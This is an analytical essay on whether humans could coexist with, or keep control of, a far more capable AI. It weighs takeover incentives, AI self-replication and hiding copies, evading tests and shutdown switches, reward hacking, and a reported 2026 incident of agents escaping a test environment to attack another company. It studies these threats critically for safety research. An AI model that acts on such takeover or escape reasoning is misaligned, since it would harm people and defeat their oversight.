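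In a small example of AI agents learning to control resources, OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in. The hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it away before the seekers could reach it. Neither team earned rewards for using blocks or ramps, but controlling them helped both. Carlsmith cautions that the simulated world was very simple and that the researchers seem to have designed it to see whether agents would discover tools.

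Whether this kind of reasoning leads to a takeover depends on the cost. Grace says that taking over the universe would help her find romance, but it is much too expensive to be worth trying. Suppose an AI achieves $V$ by working within the limits that people set, $W$ if it seizes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. Trying pays only if its chance of success, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{V}{W}$$

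An AI that aims to raise a shop's sales this year might achieve 95 percent as much by cooperating with people as it could with total control, so it would need a better than 95 percent chance of success to have a reason to seize control. An AI that aims to have as much computing power as possible, forever, might achieve only 1 percent as much by cooperating, so a 2 percent chance would be enough. Greater capability raises the chance of success, so an AI could acquire a reason to seize control without any change in its goal.

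Most of the goals that companies give AI are more like the shop's, which supports Grace's argument. She also doubts that AI has to pursue any goal single-mindedly. A household robot could keep a house tidy using a huge number of fixed responses, such as going north whenever it is in the hallway, without ever searching for new ways to tidy. But she was writing in 2022, and companies have since worked hard to build agents that search for ways to complete open-ended tasks.

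The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. His main example in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is chess programs, which now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than they used to be. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can't represent anything beyond the board, including the person who might switch it off.

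Boudry attributes most apparent deception and blackmail by language models to their skill at continuing a story, since a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. He may well be right, but a model that can send emails and run programs could do real damage by acting out the story.

A superintelligence and people might ignore each other, as most species do, if they used different resources. People who generate solar power take almost nothing that ants eat, and a superintelligence might likewise use energy sources that people can't. At present, though, AI runs on the same power grids as hospitals and homes. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports researchers' warning that a self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Even a superintelligence that used different resources could harm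 people by taking up enough space. Most ant species disappeared where people planted oil palm in Borneo, although people weren't competing with them for food.

### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives another reason to expect conflict, which doesn't depend on AI working out that power is useful. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies sell a variety of models, build new ones from old ones, and imitate whichever do best.

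Hendrycks argues that the most successful systems will tend to be selfish, meaning they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other firms copy it. A system that is awkward to switch off, perhaps because a business relies on it every day, will also tend to outlast one that isn't.

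In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply that the three conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. Dairy cows meet them too, yet farmers have bred cows to be docile. The outcome of selection depends on who or what decides which individuals reproduce. AI also changes differently from wild animals, because engineers can foresee some effects of a change, redesign whole systems at once and borrow features from competitors. Customers mostly want obedient AI, so the market could be domesticating it. Boudry and Friederich accept, however, that superintelligent AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

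In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. But they find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. Farmers select cattle for milk or meat, which doesn't make the cattle better at escaping. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control cattle because they have more of that ability.

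Breeders also get what they select for, which may not be what they want, as with flat-faced dogs. Carlsmith points out that developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Boudry cites models' improving scores on safety tests as a sign that domestication is working, but this problem makes the scores weaker evidence of that.

Keeping control of AI reproduction could also be difficult, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders took dogs in many different directions, and that having many selectors likewise makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. That is plausible for most AI systems, but a single line that copied itself and evaded removal could be enough to start an ecosystem scenario, much as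 about two dozen rabbits colonised Australia.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry agrees that governments should probably ban AI agents that replicate themselves in the wild. The two sides mainly disagree about how close such agents are.

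### People, bacteria and software

People can't get rid of bacteria despite being far more intelligent, but this may not mean that a superintelligence couldn't get rid of people. Bacteria persist largely because they are small, numerous and quick to breed, which people are not by comparison. Software is more like bacteria, since it can be copied quickly and in large numbers.

| | *E. coli* | People | AI software |
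|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | About 20 minutes in rich broth | About 25 years | Minutes for a copy, usually months for a new model |
| Numbers | Billions in a small flask | Just over 8 billion | As many as the available hardware can run |
| Copying | Nearly exact | Each parent passes on half of their genes, and children learn for years | Exact, including everything the original has learned |
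| Hiding places | Guts, soil, water, healthy carriers | Remote places, but people need food, water and shelter | Almost any large disk for a stored copy, suitable chips for a running one |

Copying an AI model means transferring a file. A one-terabyte model would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. If 99 percent of the copies disappeared and the rest doubled every 13 minutes, they would recover in about an hour and a half, provided enough hardware was free. *E. coli* would need a little over two hours. A human population growing by 2 percent a year, close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown, would need about 230 years. People reproduce slowly, as gorillas do, so the survival of bacteria alongside humans gives people little reassurance.

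AI also differs from bacteria in ways that help people. Natural selection can't act on exact copies because they don't vary, so a defence that stops one copy may stop them all, whereas a flask of bacteria nearly always contains mutants, some of which may survive. The most capable models also need specialised chips, usually in data centres that are large, expensive and easy to find. A copy stored on an ordinary disk does nothing by itself, like a virus outside a cell, although it could run again if someone moved it to suitable hardware.

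However, an AI could plan, which a bacterial lineage can't. It could examine why one copy had failed, change its own code and send the change to every other copy. It could plan like a person and copy itself as fast as a microbe, and none of the species in the animal cases could do both.

Müller and colleagues think that AI that evolves could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. They warn that imperfect attempts to contain it would favour the variants that escape, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate, but he expects an arms race that neither side wins. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in one for decades without a true catastrophe, and in nature parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

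Boudry admits in a footnote that people are an exception, because they drove several of the largest prehistoric animals to extinction. This exception matters a great deal because it is the only example in which one side could plan far better than the other. He answers that people, unlike the mammoths, would have well-behaved AI to defend them. That could make the contest much more even, but only if people could trust the AI on their side.

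Holding out against AI the way bacteria hold out against people would also be a limited success. *Staphylococcus aureus* survives, but it doesn't control how hospitals work or which antibiotics doctors prescribe. People in the same position would survive but would have lost control.

### What people have on their side

People are hard to exterminate because there are more than eight billion of them, spread across the world. By the formula for slow-breeding animals, a population that can grow by 2 percent a year shrinks only if extra deaths exceed about 2 percent a year. For people, that would be about 160 million extra deaths in the first year. People count their dead and would look for the cause, whereas mammoths could decline for centuries without anyone noticing. Numbers and dispersal help much less against a threat that reaches nearly everyone at once. Carlsmith mentions biological weapons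 and attacks on supplies of food, water and energy. Most city dwellers would soon go hungry if deliveries stopped.

People can also respond through institutions, as no other species can. Carlsmith expects that serious AI incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He notes that the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that scientists have avoided cloning people mainly for ethical reasons. His counterexample is climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s. As with climate change, many companies and countries would have to restrain themselves at the same time.

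People's strongest advantage today is probably their control of hardware. Unlike bacteria, which find their own food, AI depends on chips, cables and power stations that people build and repair. An AI that destroyed human society now would soon stop working too. But this dependence might only delay a conflict, because an AI with long-term goals would have reason to wait until machines could do the repairs. Hendrycks also expects AI to become so deeply involved in power grids and financial systems that people would be reluctant to switch it off.

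People also move first, since they decide what to build and when to release it, and they can act while AI still does only a small share of the world's thinking. Grace argues that a long period like this would give people experience dealing with attempts to grab power. Competition could shorten it, since a company that stops to investigate a problem may fall behind one that carries on. Acting early against other species has sometimes made a large difference, as when New Zealand removed its first fire ants.

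## Whether people could keep control of a much more capable AI

If people built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the less intelligent party would be controlling the more intelligent one, which is rare. "The only good example I know of is a baby controlling a mother," said Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, on 6 December 2024 in the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He added that the two differ little in intelligence and that it took a lot of evolution to give the baby that control.

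A newborn can achieve almost nothing by itself, so the gap between it and its mother is wide by the definition used here. Hinton presumably means that they have the same kind of brain. The baby will also catch up within about twenty years, whereas people would not catch up with a superintelligence.

Hinton has since turned the example into a proposal. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he urged developers to give AI "maternal instincts", according to Rogelberg's *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). He repeated the proposal in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).

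### Why a baby's cry works

In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025), Hinton explains that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones affect her behaviour, that being kind to the baby feels rewarding, and that she truly cares about it. Natural selection favoured these traits because a mother shares genes with her baby, as the cells of a body do with each other, though she shares only half of hers.

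Even so, the baby doesn't get everything it demands. Suppose extra milk benefits the baby by $B$ but harms a future full sibling by $C$. The mother is equally related to both, so selection favours giving the milk only if $B > C$. The baby is twice as closely related to itself as to its sibling, so selection favours demanding the milk whenever $B > C/2$. When $B$ is between $C/2$ and $C$, the baby cries for milk, but the mother passes on more of her genes by refusing, and she decides whether to give it. The biologist Robert Trivers used this reasoning in 1974 to explain why young mammals resist weaning.

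A baby can get milk and company by crying, but can't choose the family's home or refuse a vaccination. In *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a mother of two doubts that babies control their mothers, and adds that maternal instinct fades and sometimes gives way to exhaustion. A commenter replies, fairly, that developers wouldn't have to copy the exhaustion, but they would have to replace the causes of the care. An AI has no hormones and shares no genes with people, so its care would have to come from training and survive every later change to the system.

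IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligence put human safety first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) is an early attempt to find one. It aims for a neural network that learns to care and then can't give up that care for its own reward, however valuable its other goals become.

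Hinton also argues that an AI able to rewrite its own code wouldn't want to delete its maternal instinct. He compares it to a mother who may long to sleep when her baby cries but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to any goal. An AI that cared about people slightly wrongly, for example by wanting them calm rather than free, would have just as much reason to protect that goal. So even if Hinton is right that the care would last, developers would still have to give the AI the right kind.

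Even if Hinton's proposal succeeded, people would not be in charge. He starts from an example in which the less capable party has control, but he ends up recommending AI that controls people kindly. He accepts that people would have to stop thinking of themselves as the boss, and TechCentral.ie quotes his remark that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Care can also go with harm, as when a shepherd protects a flock but culls some of the sheep. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes testing AI for this mixture of care and harm.

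### Control without understanding

A cuckoo chick gets parental care from birds it isn't related to. Nick Davies and colleagues found in 1998 that one cuckoo chick's rapid begging calls sound like a whole nest of reed warblers, which helps persuade the adult warblers to bring enough food. A commenter on the maternal-instinct post suggests that cats do something similar to people. Karen McComb and colleagues (2009) found some support for this. Cats asking for food add a high-pitched note, similar to a baby's cry, to their purr. But the cat's owner still decides whether it goes outside, has kittens or sees a vet.

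Some parasites can control a more intelligent host without understanding it. One fungus makes an ant bite a leaf and die there, which might encourage people who doubt that they will ever understand a superintelligence. But the fungus has only narrow control over the ant, and natural selection took a vast number of generations to find the mechanism, with most spores failing along the way. The ants also changed slowly enough for the fungus to keep up. AI models change much faster than ants, and people couldn't risk many failures with a superintelligence.

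The nearest human equivalent to the fungus's control of an ant is probably a switch that cuts off an AI's power. It is just as narrow, and people could use it without understanding the AI's reasoning. But a superintelligence could find out about the switch and plan around it, which an ant can't do with the fungus.

### People who work for ants

Even an obedient superintelligence might be hard to instruct. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explores this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through imaginary memoirs by people who serve ants. He calls these people "aligned" with the ants if they do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it, rather than what people think would be good for ants.

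In the first memoir, people build bridges for their ant colonies and rush to spear any anteater, with little regard for their own safety. They do both jobs well and find them satisfying. When the ants begin to die of a disease, the people carry on with their usual tasks while the colonies collapse. They have never studied disease, because no ant could have asked them to. A helper that does only the jobs its overseers can think of may never discover other ways to help them.

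The people in the second memoir have more freedom, and they still get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside ant colonies and spear them. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants first, which saddens the people, but on average the arrangement gives them the most satisfaction. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

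The usual example of a badly chosen goal is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Conitzer points out that people can foresee this outcome. The ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and they couldn't understand one even if it were explained to them afterwards.

The fifth memoir describes a rule meant to prevent such surprises. People may study whatever they like, but they may act only in ways that ants can recognise. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and lead infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal drug would work better, but the rule forbids it because it is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse. The rule might not even stop people from cheating, since they could steer ants towards an anteater and then kill the anteater at the last moment.

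The second outcome is much worse than the other two. The ants in the first and fifth memoirs die of a disease that would have killed them anyway, so they lose only help they might have had. Anteater farms leave ants worse off than if there had been no people. A cautious colony might therefore prefer the rule in the fifth memoir. But a neighbouring colony that allowed the antifungal would survive the epidemic, and people who tightly limit their AI could likewise face pressure from less cautious rivals.

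Conitzer wrote seven memoirs, including one about people who may only give the ants information and one about a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. He concludes that none of the arrangements is completely satisfactory. Many approaches that researchers can test today don't seem suited to an AI as far above people as people are above ants, though they may be valuable for less capable systems. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, but he thinks solving it means facing some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are facts about right and wrong that a superintelligence could discover for itself.

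Conitzer assumes that engineers can make the AI follow its instructions, and he doesn't ask whether it would want to or whether obedience would be good. He also assumes that people don't enhance their own brains. He admits that his analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, because people and ants both evolved, while people make AI.

Another difference is that an ant can't follow any explanation, while a person can follow at least part of most explanations. Conitzer accepts that human understanding may keep growing through language and culture, but he doubts that everything important lies within its reach. His example is quantum physics, which people still find deeply unintuitive after a century. But engineers use quantum physics to design lasers and computer chips, which shows that people can work with something they find baffling as long as they can check its predictions.

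### Judging and overriding a more capable party

People already delegate decisions to experts who know more than they do. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that this works only because the experts and the people relying on them have roughly comparable minds. Rost runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI.

One of his examples is central banks. Elected politicians are often tempted to boost the economy now even if that raises inflation later, so many countries let an independent bank set interest rates. The bankers know more about monetary policy than most legislators, but they remain accountable. They publish minutes of their meetings, they have to justify their decisions to legislators, and politicians can eventually replace them. With help from staff economists, legislators can tell whether inflation is on target and whether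 the bankers' explanations make sense.

These checks also work separately, so a bank that publishes very little may still have to answer awkward questions. If each of the three checks misses one serious mistake in five, and they are independent, all three will miss the same mistake only once in 125 cases.

Rost argues that a superintelligence would make the three checks fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. The overseers might not be able to follow its published reasoning or tell whether its answers were honest, and it might find ways around any penalty. In the worst case, whatever defeated one check would defeat the others, and the three together would miss one serious mistake in five.

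People could instead judge a superintelligence by its results, as patients judge a treatment by whether they recover. Rost considers this the most promising route but sees two difficulties. The AI might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might influence the measurements people use to judge it.

Overseers also need the practical ability to override a decision, as well as the legal right. In 458 BC the Roman Senate gave Cincinnatus emergency powers for up to six months. According to the traditional account, he dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that a Roman dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. A superintelligence might face no such consequences. People could then shut it down only if it was willing, or if some barrier it couldn't get around kept it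 from resisting. Nobody knows how to guarantee either for a system that capable, though Rost says an AI might decide for its own reasons that keeping people's trust was worthwhile.

Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition. He calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the other party well enough for the checks to work, so the checks must fail when the gap is radical. This leaves open how large the gap has to be. Judging an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two numbers to check that they give a third, even if finding those two numbers would take a computer years. So people might be able to oversee an AI far ahead of them in mathematics, but not one equally far ahead in economic policy, where a mistake could take decades to show. Experiments with AI models have generally found that weaker overseers do worse as the gap grows.

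### What designing AI changes

As Carlsmith notes, people can shape the AI they build, so the fate of other apes doesn't settle what will happen to people. They choose what the AI learns from and what it is rewarded for. They can also run thousands of tests on the same model and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even the farmers who domesticated cattle had far less influence, since they could only choose which of their animals to breed.

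LeCun relies on this advantage. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants to build AI that can act only to achieve particular goals, within fixed limits that would serve the same purpose as an animal's instincts. These would include empathy, subservience to people and simple rules such as "Don't run people over." TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes him as calling Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. But LeCun's AI would pursue objectives that people gave it, while Hinton's would decide for itself what was good for them. It is also much easier to define running someone over than to say exactly what empathy requires.

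Hinton doubts that people design AI in the way this reply requires. In his Nobel interview, he says that programmers write a neural network's learning procedure, but the network then extracts its own structure from data, and nobody knows exactly how the result will work. He compares training to bringing up a child, in which parents can reward and punish but mostly have to set a good example. He complains that chatbots learn from everything their developers can find, including the diaries of serial killers. Parents have a lot of influence, but their children often don't turn out as intended.

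Testing may also become less useful as AI improves. In 2024 Hinton thought that bias would be easier to measure in AI than in people, because people behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. He called this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. ABC Color reports that by October 2026 he was warning that AI systems might also behave differently if they detected a test.

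A wider gap could make control easier in one way, because a more intelligent AI might better understand what people mean by their instructions. In an interview described in Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, Hinton imagines telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a more intelligent one might realise that the point was to make the world better for them. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton thinks today's systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal they have been given.

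In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Building the agents and running the test did not give OpenAI enough control to prevent the attack. The loss of control was not permanent, however, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it discovered what they had done.

Engineers usually improve a design by studying its failures, as they did after aircraft crashes. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton worries that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". Developers would therefore have to find the dangerous faults while AI was still weak enough to correct. Some faults might appear only once an AI was capable enough to resist correction, so tests on weaker systems could miss them.

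## Conditions under which people and a more capable AI could coexist

An AI whose goals differed from people's would not necessarily fight them. According to the forum essay that described conquest as rare between unequal species, a powerful AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Cooperation can develop even between species that could hurt each other. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among grazing gelada monkeys and usually leave the young alone. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in about two-thirds of their attempts among geladas but only a quarter of their attempts alone. A wolf probably gains more from the monkeys' tolerance than from eating one of their young.

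The essay also claims that greater capability would not make catastrophe more likely, because a more capable AI could both destroy people and avoid them with less effort. This leaves out the value of the resources people are using. Suppose that removing people would take an AI 100 units of effort. Avoiding them would take 20, and would also mean giving up land and energy worth 50. The AI would lose 70 units by avoiding people and 100 by removing them, so it is better off leaving them alone. If it becomes a hundred times more capable, removal takes 1 unit and avoidance takes 0.2, but the land and energy are still worth 50. It would then lose 50.2 units by avoiding people and only 1 by removing them, so it is better off removing them.

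If the AI ignored people, their fate would depend on its side effects, as the fate of ants does when people clear a forest. The essay grants that an AI determined to make the Earth a perfect sphere might doom people without hostility, but suggests that one devoted to mastering the board game Go would hardly affect them. However, Go has far more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms, so an AI that tried to master it exhaustively could always use more computing power.

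An AI that avoids or ignores people has no reason to keep them alive. One that benefits from cooperating with them does.

### Trade

A common objection to the hope that AI will trade with humanity is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) disputes the assumption behind it, that ants have nothing people want or nothing people couldn't simply take. She argues that ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, check foundations for rot and carry glue into cracks. People can't take these services by force, because killing the ants would yield only dirt and a few crumbs.

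The prices would also be reasonable. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that $5 a day would tempt a colony away from foraging, and that the colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria in return. She argues that the trade doesn't happen because people can't explain the job or the payment to ants. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. People and AI can already talk to each other, so they wouldn't face the communication problem.

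Communication allows threats as well as trade. Grace's example of a simple and useful message to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you", which is a kind of deal between unequal parties. A stronger party can also get what it wants without agreement. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about 400 AD by putting them where the pests are, much as beekeepers put hives beside an orchard.

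The stronger party may also stop needing its partner. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, and that people will then be less useful to it than ants could be to people. She adds that AI might become very powerful well before that, in which case people would still be useful to it in various niches for a while.

People could still trade with an AI that is better than them at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or inspect 50 roofs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or inspect five roofs. In the time the AI takes to inspect a roof, it could produce two designs, while a person could produce only a fifth of a design in the time they take to inspect one. The AI therefore gains if it can trade the person fewer than two designs for each roof inspected.

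The argument assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If the AI could build another machine that did the person's hour of inspections for $1, it would have no reason to pay the person more than $1, and few people could live on $1 an hour. Something similar happened to working horses. As tractors and lorries became cheaper, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, even though the animals were as strong as ever.

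Unlike horses, people own land, companies and the machines themselves, so they could live on the income from these even if nobody wanted their labour. But that income would last only as long as AI systems respected people's property, or people could make them do so. Trade may also heavily favour one side. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the slower-evolving partner can get the larger share, but this result holds only under particular conditions.

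### Bargaining

Countries face a similar problem, since no higher authority reliably enforces their agreements. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why countries ever fight, given that war harms even the winner. Both sides could avoid that harm by agreeing beforehand to divide whatever is in dispute according to the likely result of a war.

Let $p$ be the stronger side's chance of winning the whole prize, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of war to the stronger and weaker sides, as shares of the prize. If both sides care about the share they can expect, the stronger side prefers peace when its share $x$ is at least $p - c_1$. The weaker side prefers peace when $x$ is no more than $p + c_2$. Both therefore prefer any deal in the range

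$$p - c_1 \le x \le p + c_2$$

If the stronger side would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would suffer losses of 0.1, any deal that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. If the stronger side's chance of winning is instead 0.99, and its losses would be only 0.001 while the weaker side's would be 0.1, the stronger side won't accept less than 0.989, so the weaker side gets at most 0.011.

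A large gap in capability can lead to peace, but on terrible terms for the weaker side. If people needed 5 percent of the world's energy and farmland to survive, a deal that left them with 1 percent would be little better than defeat.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to mislead. Suppose fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute, and an AI believes it has an 80% chance of winning while people put its chance at 50%. The AI will insist on at least 70% of what is in dispute, but people will concede no more than 60%. Sharing information honestly could remove the disagreement, but a side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Proving its strength can also weaken it. If a side relies on a secret flaw in the other's software,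 for example, revealing the flaw makes it useless.

The other reason is that one side may be unable to convince the other that it will keep a deal. This matters most when the balance of power is changing. Suppose people would win a war against AI with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.1 next year. The prize is worth 1 each year, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. Fighting now is worth $0.7 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.3$ to people. If they wait, the AI could give them the whole prize this year, but next year it would concede at most 0.2, because it could expect 0.8 from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, so people attack this year.

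Both sides would do better if the AI could guarantee people 0.4 next year, but by then it would have no reason to keep that promise. A slower shift in power would remove the problem. If people's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, the AI would be willing to concede up to 0.7 next year, and waiting could be worth as much as 1.7 to people. Powell (2006) also finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

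Fearon finds other explanations for war more convincing than the idea that countries fight because some things can't be divided. People and an AI could bargain even over an off switch, which either works or doesn't, because the side that gave way could receive something else in return.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and whose power is roughly equal. He expects both of Fearon's problems to be worse than they are between countries. AI's abilities are hard to measure and its reasoning is hard to interpret, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. AI might also improve in sudden jumps, or by redesigning itself, which would make long-term promises hard to believe.

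Goldstein adds that people and AI systems might not find natural limits to a war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or stop at a river because both have cities and territory, but AI systems may have no cities, territory, or civilians to protect.

He proposes measuring AI's abilities better, capping how much they increase, and making AI and people more similar. The first two follow directly from the model, because better measurement reduces disagreement and a cap slows the shift in power. He suggests that governments could even grant AI systems territory or citizenship. Territory would give AI something to lose, but it is riskier because it would also give AI a base from which to fight. Citizenship would need new voting rules, because a system that could copy itself a million times might otherwise cast a million votes.

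The model is less useful for a superintelligence. Goldstein excludes AI far stronger than people because it would lose almost nothing in a conflict, just as a person loses almost nothing by stepping on an ant-hill. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that negotiation between people and such an AI would probably fail because it relies on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other. If one found a reliable way to destroy the other safely, that reason for peace would disappear. Bengio and colleagues also expect a self-preserving AI to keep a deal only until it could take over.

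Fearon's model partly contradicts this, since even two very unequal sides can have a deal that both prefer to war. But the range of such deals shrinks as war becomes less damaging to them, and the stronger side gets almost everything in dispute. Bengio and colleagues are therefore right that people should not count on negotiation for a good outcome, even if an agreement is possible.

Before AI becomes that strong, people might attack because they expect to be weaker later. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI might also act early, with a plan it knows could fail, if it expects its developers to replace it with a newer version.

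Some writers compare AI to an invasive species, because developers design it to do what people do. Britain's red squirrels show what can happen to a native species. People brought grey squirrels from North America in the nineteenth century, and reds have since disappeared from most of England and Wales. The greys compete with them for food and carry a virus that kills reds but rarely harms greys. Reds survive in much of Scotland, and they recovered on the Welsh island of Anglesey after people removed the greys.

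The comparison is limited because grey squirrels eat red squirrels' food, whereas AI would mostly take people's jobs. People need jobs mainly to pay for food and housing, which they could arrange to share in some other way. An AI that competed with people for land and energy would be much more like the grey squirrels.

Being needed by the stronger side protects the weaker side only if the stronger side has no substitute for it. Bengio and colleagues contrast invasive species with predators, which they say can't hunt their prey to extinction because they need it to survive. But a predator with other food can wipe out a species it likes to eat, as prehistoric hunters probably did with the mammoth.

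### Dependence

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. In a draft paper from November, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study when natural selection would favour such kindness.

The model divides AI into lineages, such as families of models that share the same weights. Each lineage consists of many instances, or running copies. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either does something that benefits people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses all its resources to make more copies of its lineage, which they call self-directed behaviour. Aligned behaviour uses a fraction $c$ of the instance's resources, so it slows the lineage's growth.

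Selection favours aligned behaviour only if people treat the helpful AI instances better than the others. If one lineage of AI makes people in general healthier and richer, they can support more AI of every kind, so selfish lineages benefit without helping and the helpful one gains no advantage over them.

In the model, each cycle has a probability $p$ of a failure that hits every instance of a lineage at once, for example through a fault in the weights or the power supply. People then restore some instances and try to choose the aligned ones. A lineage can therefore help people as insurance against not being restored.

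Suppose that $p$ is 0.02 and $c$ is 0.10, that people restore every aligned instance and no others, and that AI can't restore itself. A lineage that never helps people grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. One that always helps survives the failure intact but grows 10 percent less in every normal cycle. A lineage does best when 20 percent of its instances help. After 50 cycles with one failure, it would be about 13 times as large as one that always helped, even though the failure destroyed 80 percent of it.

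People's judgment won't be perfect, and AI may learn to repair itself. Let $s$ be the probability that people restore an aligned instance, and $1 - s$ the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let $h$ be the AI's own capacity for restoration divided by people's. When $s$ is more than one half, the aligned share that selection favours is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)\,h}{2s-1}$$

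where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, and the third for the AI's ability to manage without them. With the same $p$ and $c$, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of people's choices ($s$) | AI's own capacity relative to people's ($h$) | Aligned share |
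|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

Aligned behaviour requires both that AI depends on people and that people choose accurately. It disappears if people's accuracy falls below about 86 percent, even when AI depends on them completely. It also disappears once AI has about a fifth of people's capacity for restoration, however accurately people choose.

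People can do better by also rewarding aligned instances in normal times, for example with more computing power. If the extra reward makes up for what an instance loses by helping, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps.

Several changes could undermine the arrangement. An AI lineage might spend resources on restoring itself instead of helping people. In the model, it switches completely once self-repair gives more protection for the same resources. AI systems might also become so numerous that people's limited capacity to restore them would be spread too thinly to matter. People might also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still share the benefits.

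Natural selection would take many cycles to produce the switch to self-repair. But an AI that could plan might make the switch much faster, and Bengio and colleagues think a self-preserving AI would have good reason to do so.

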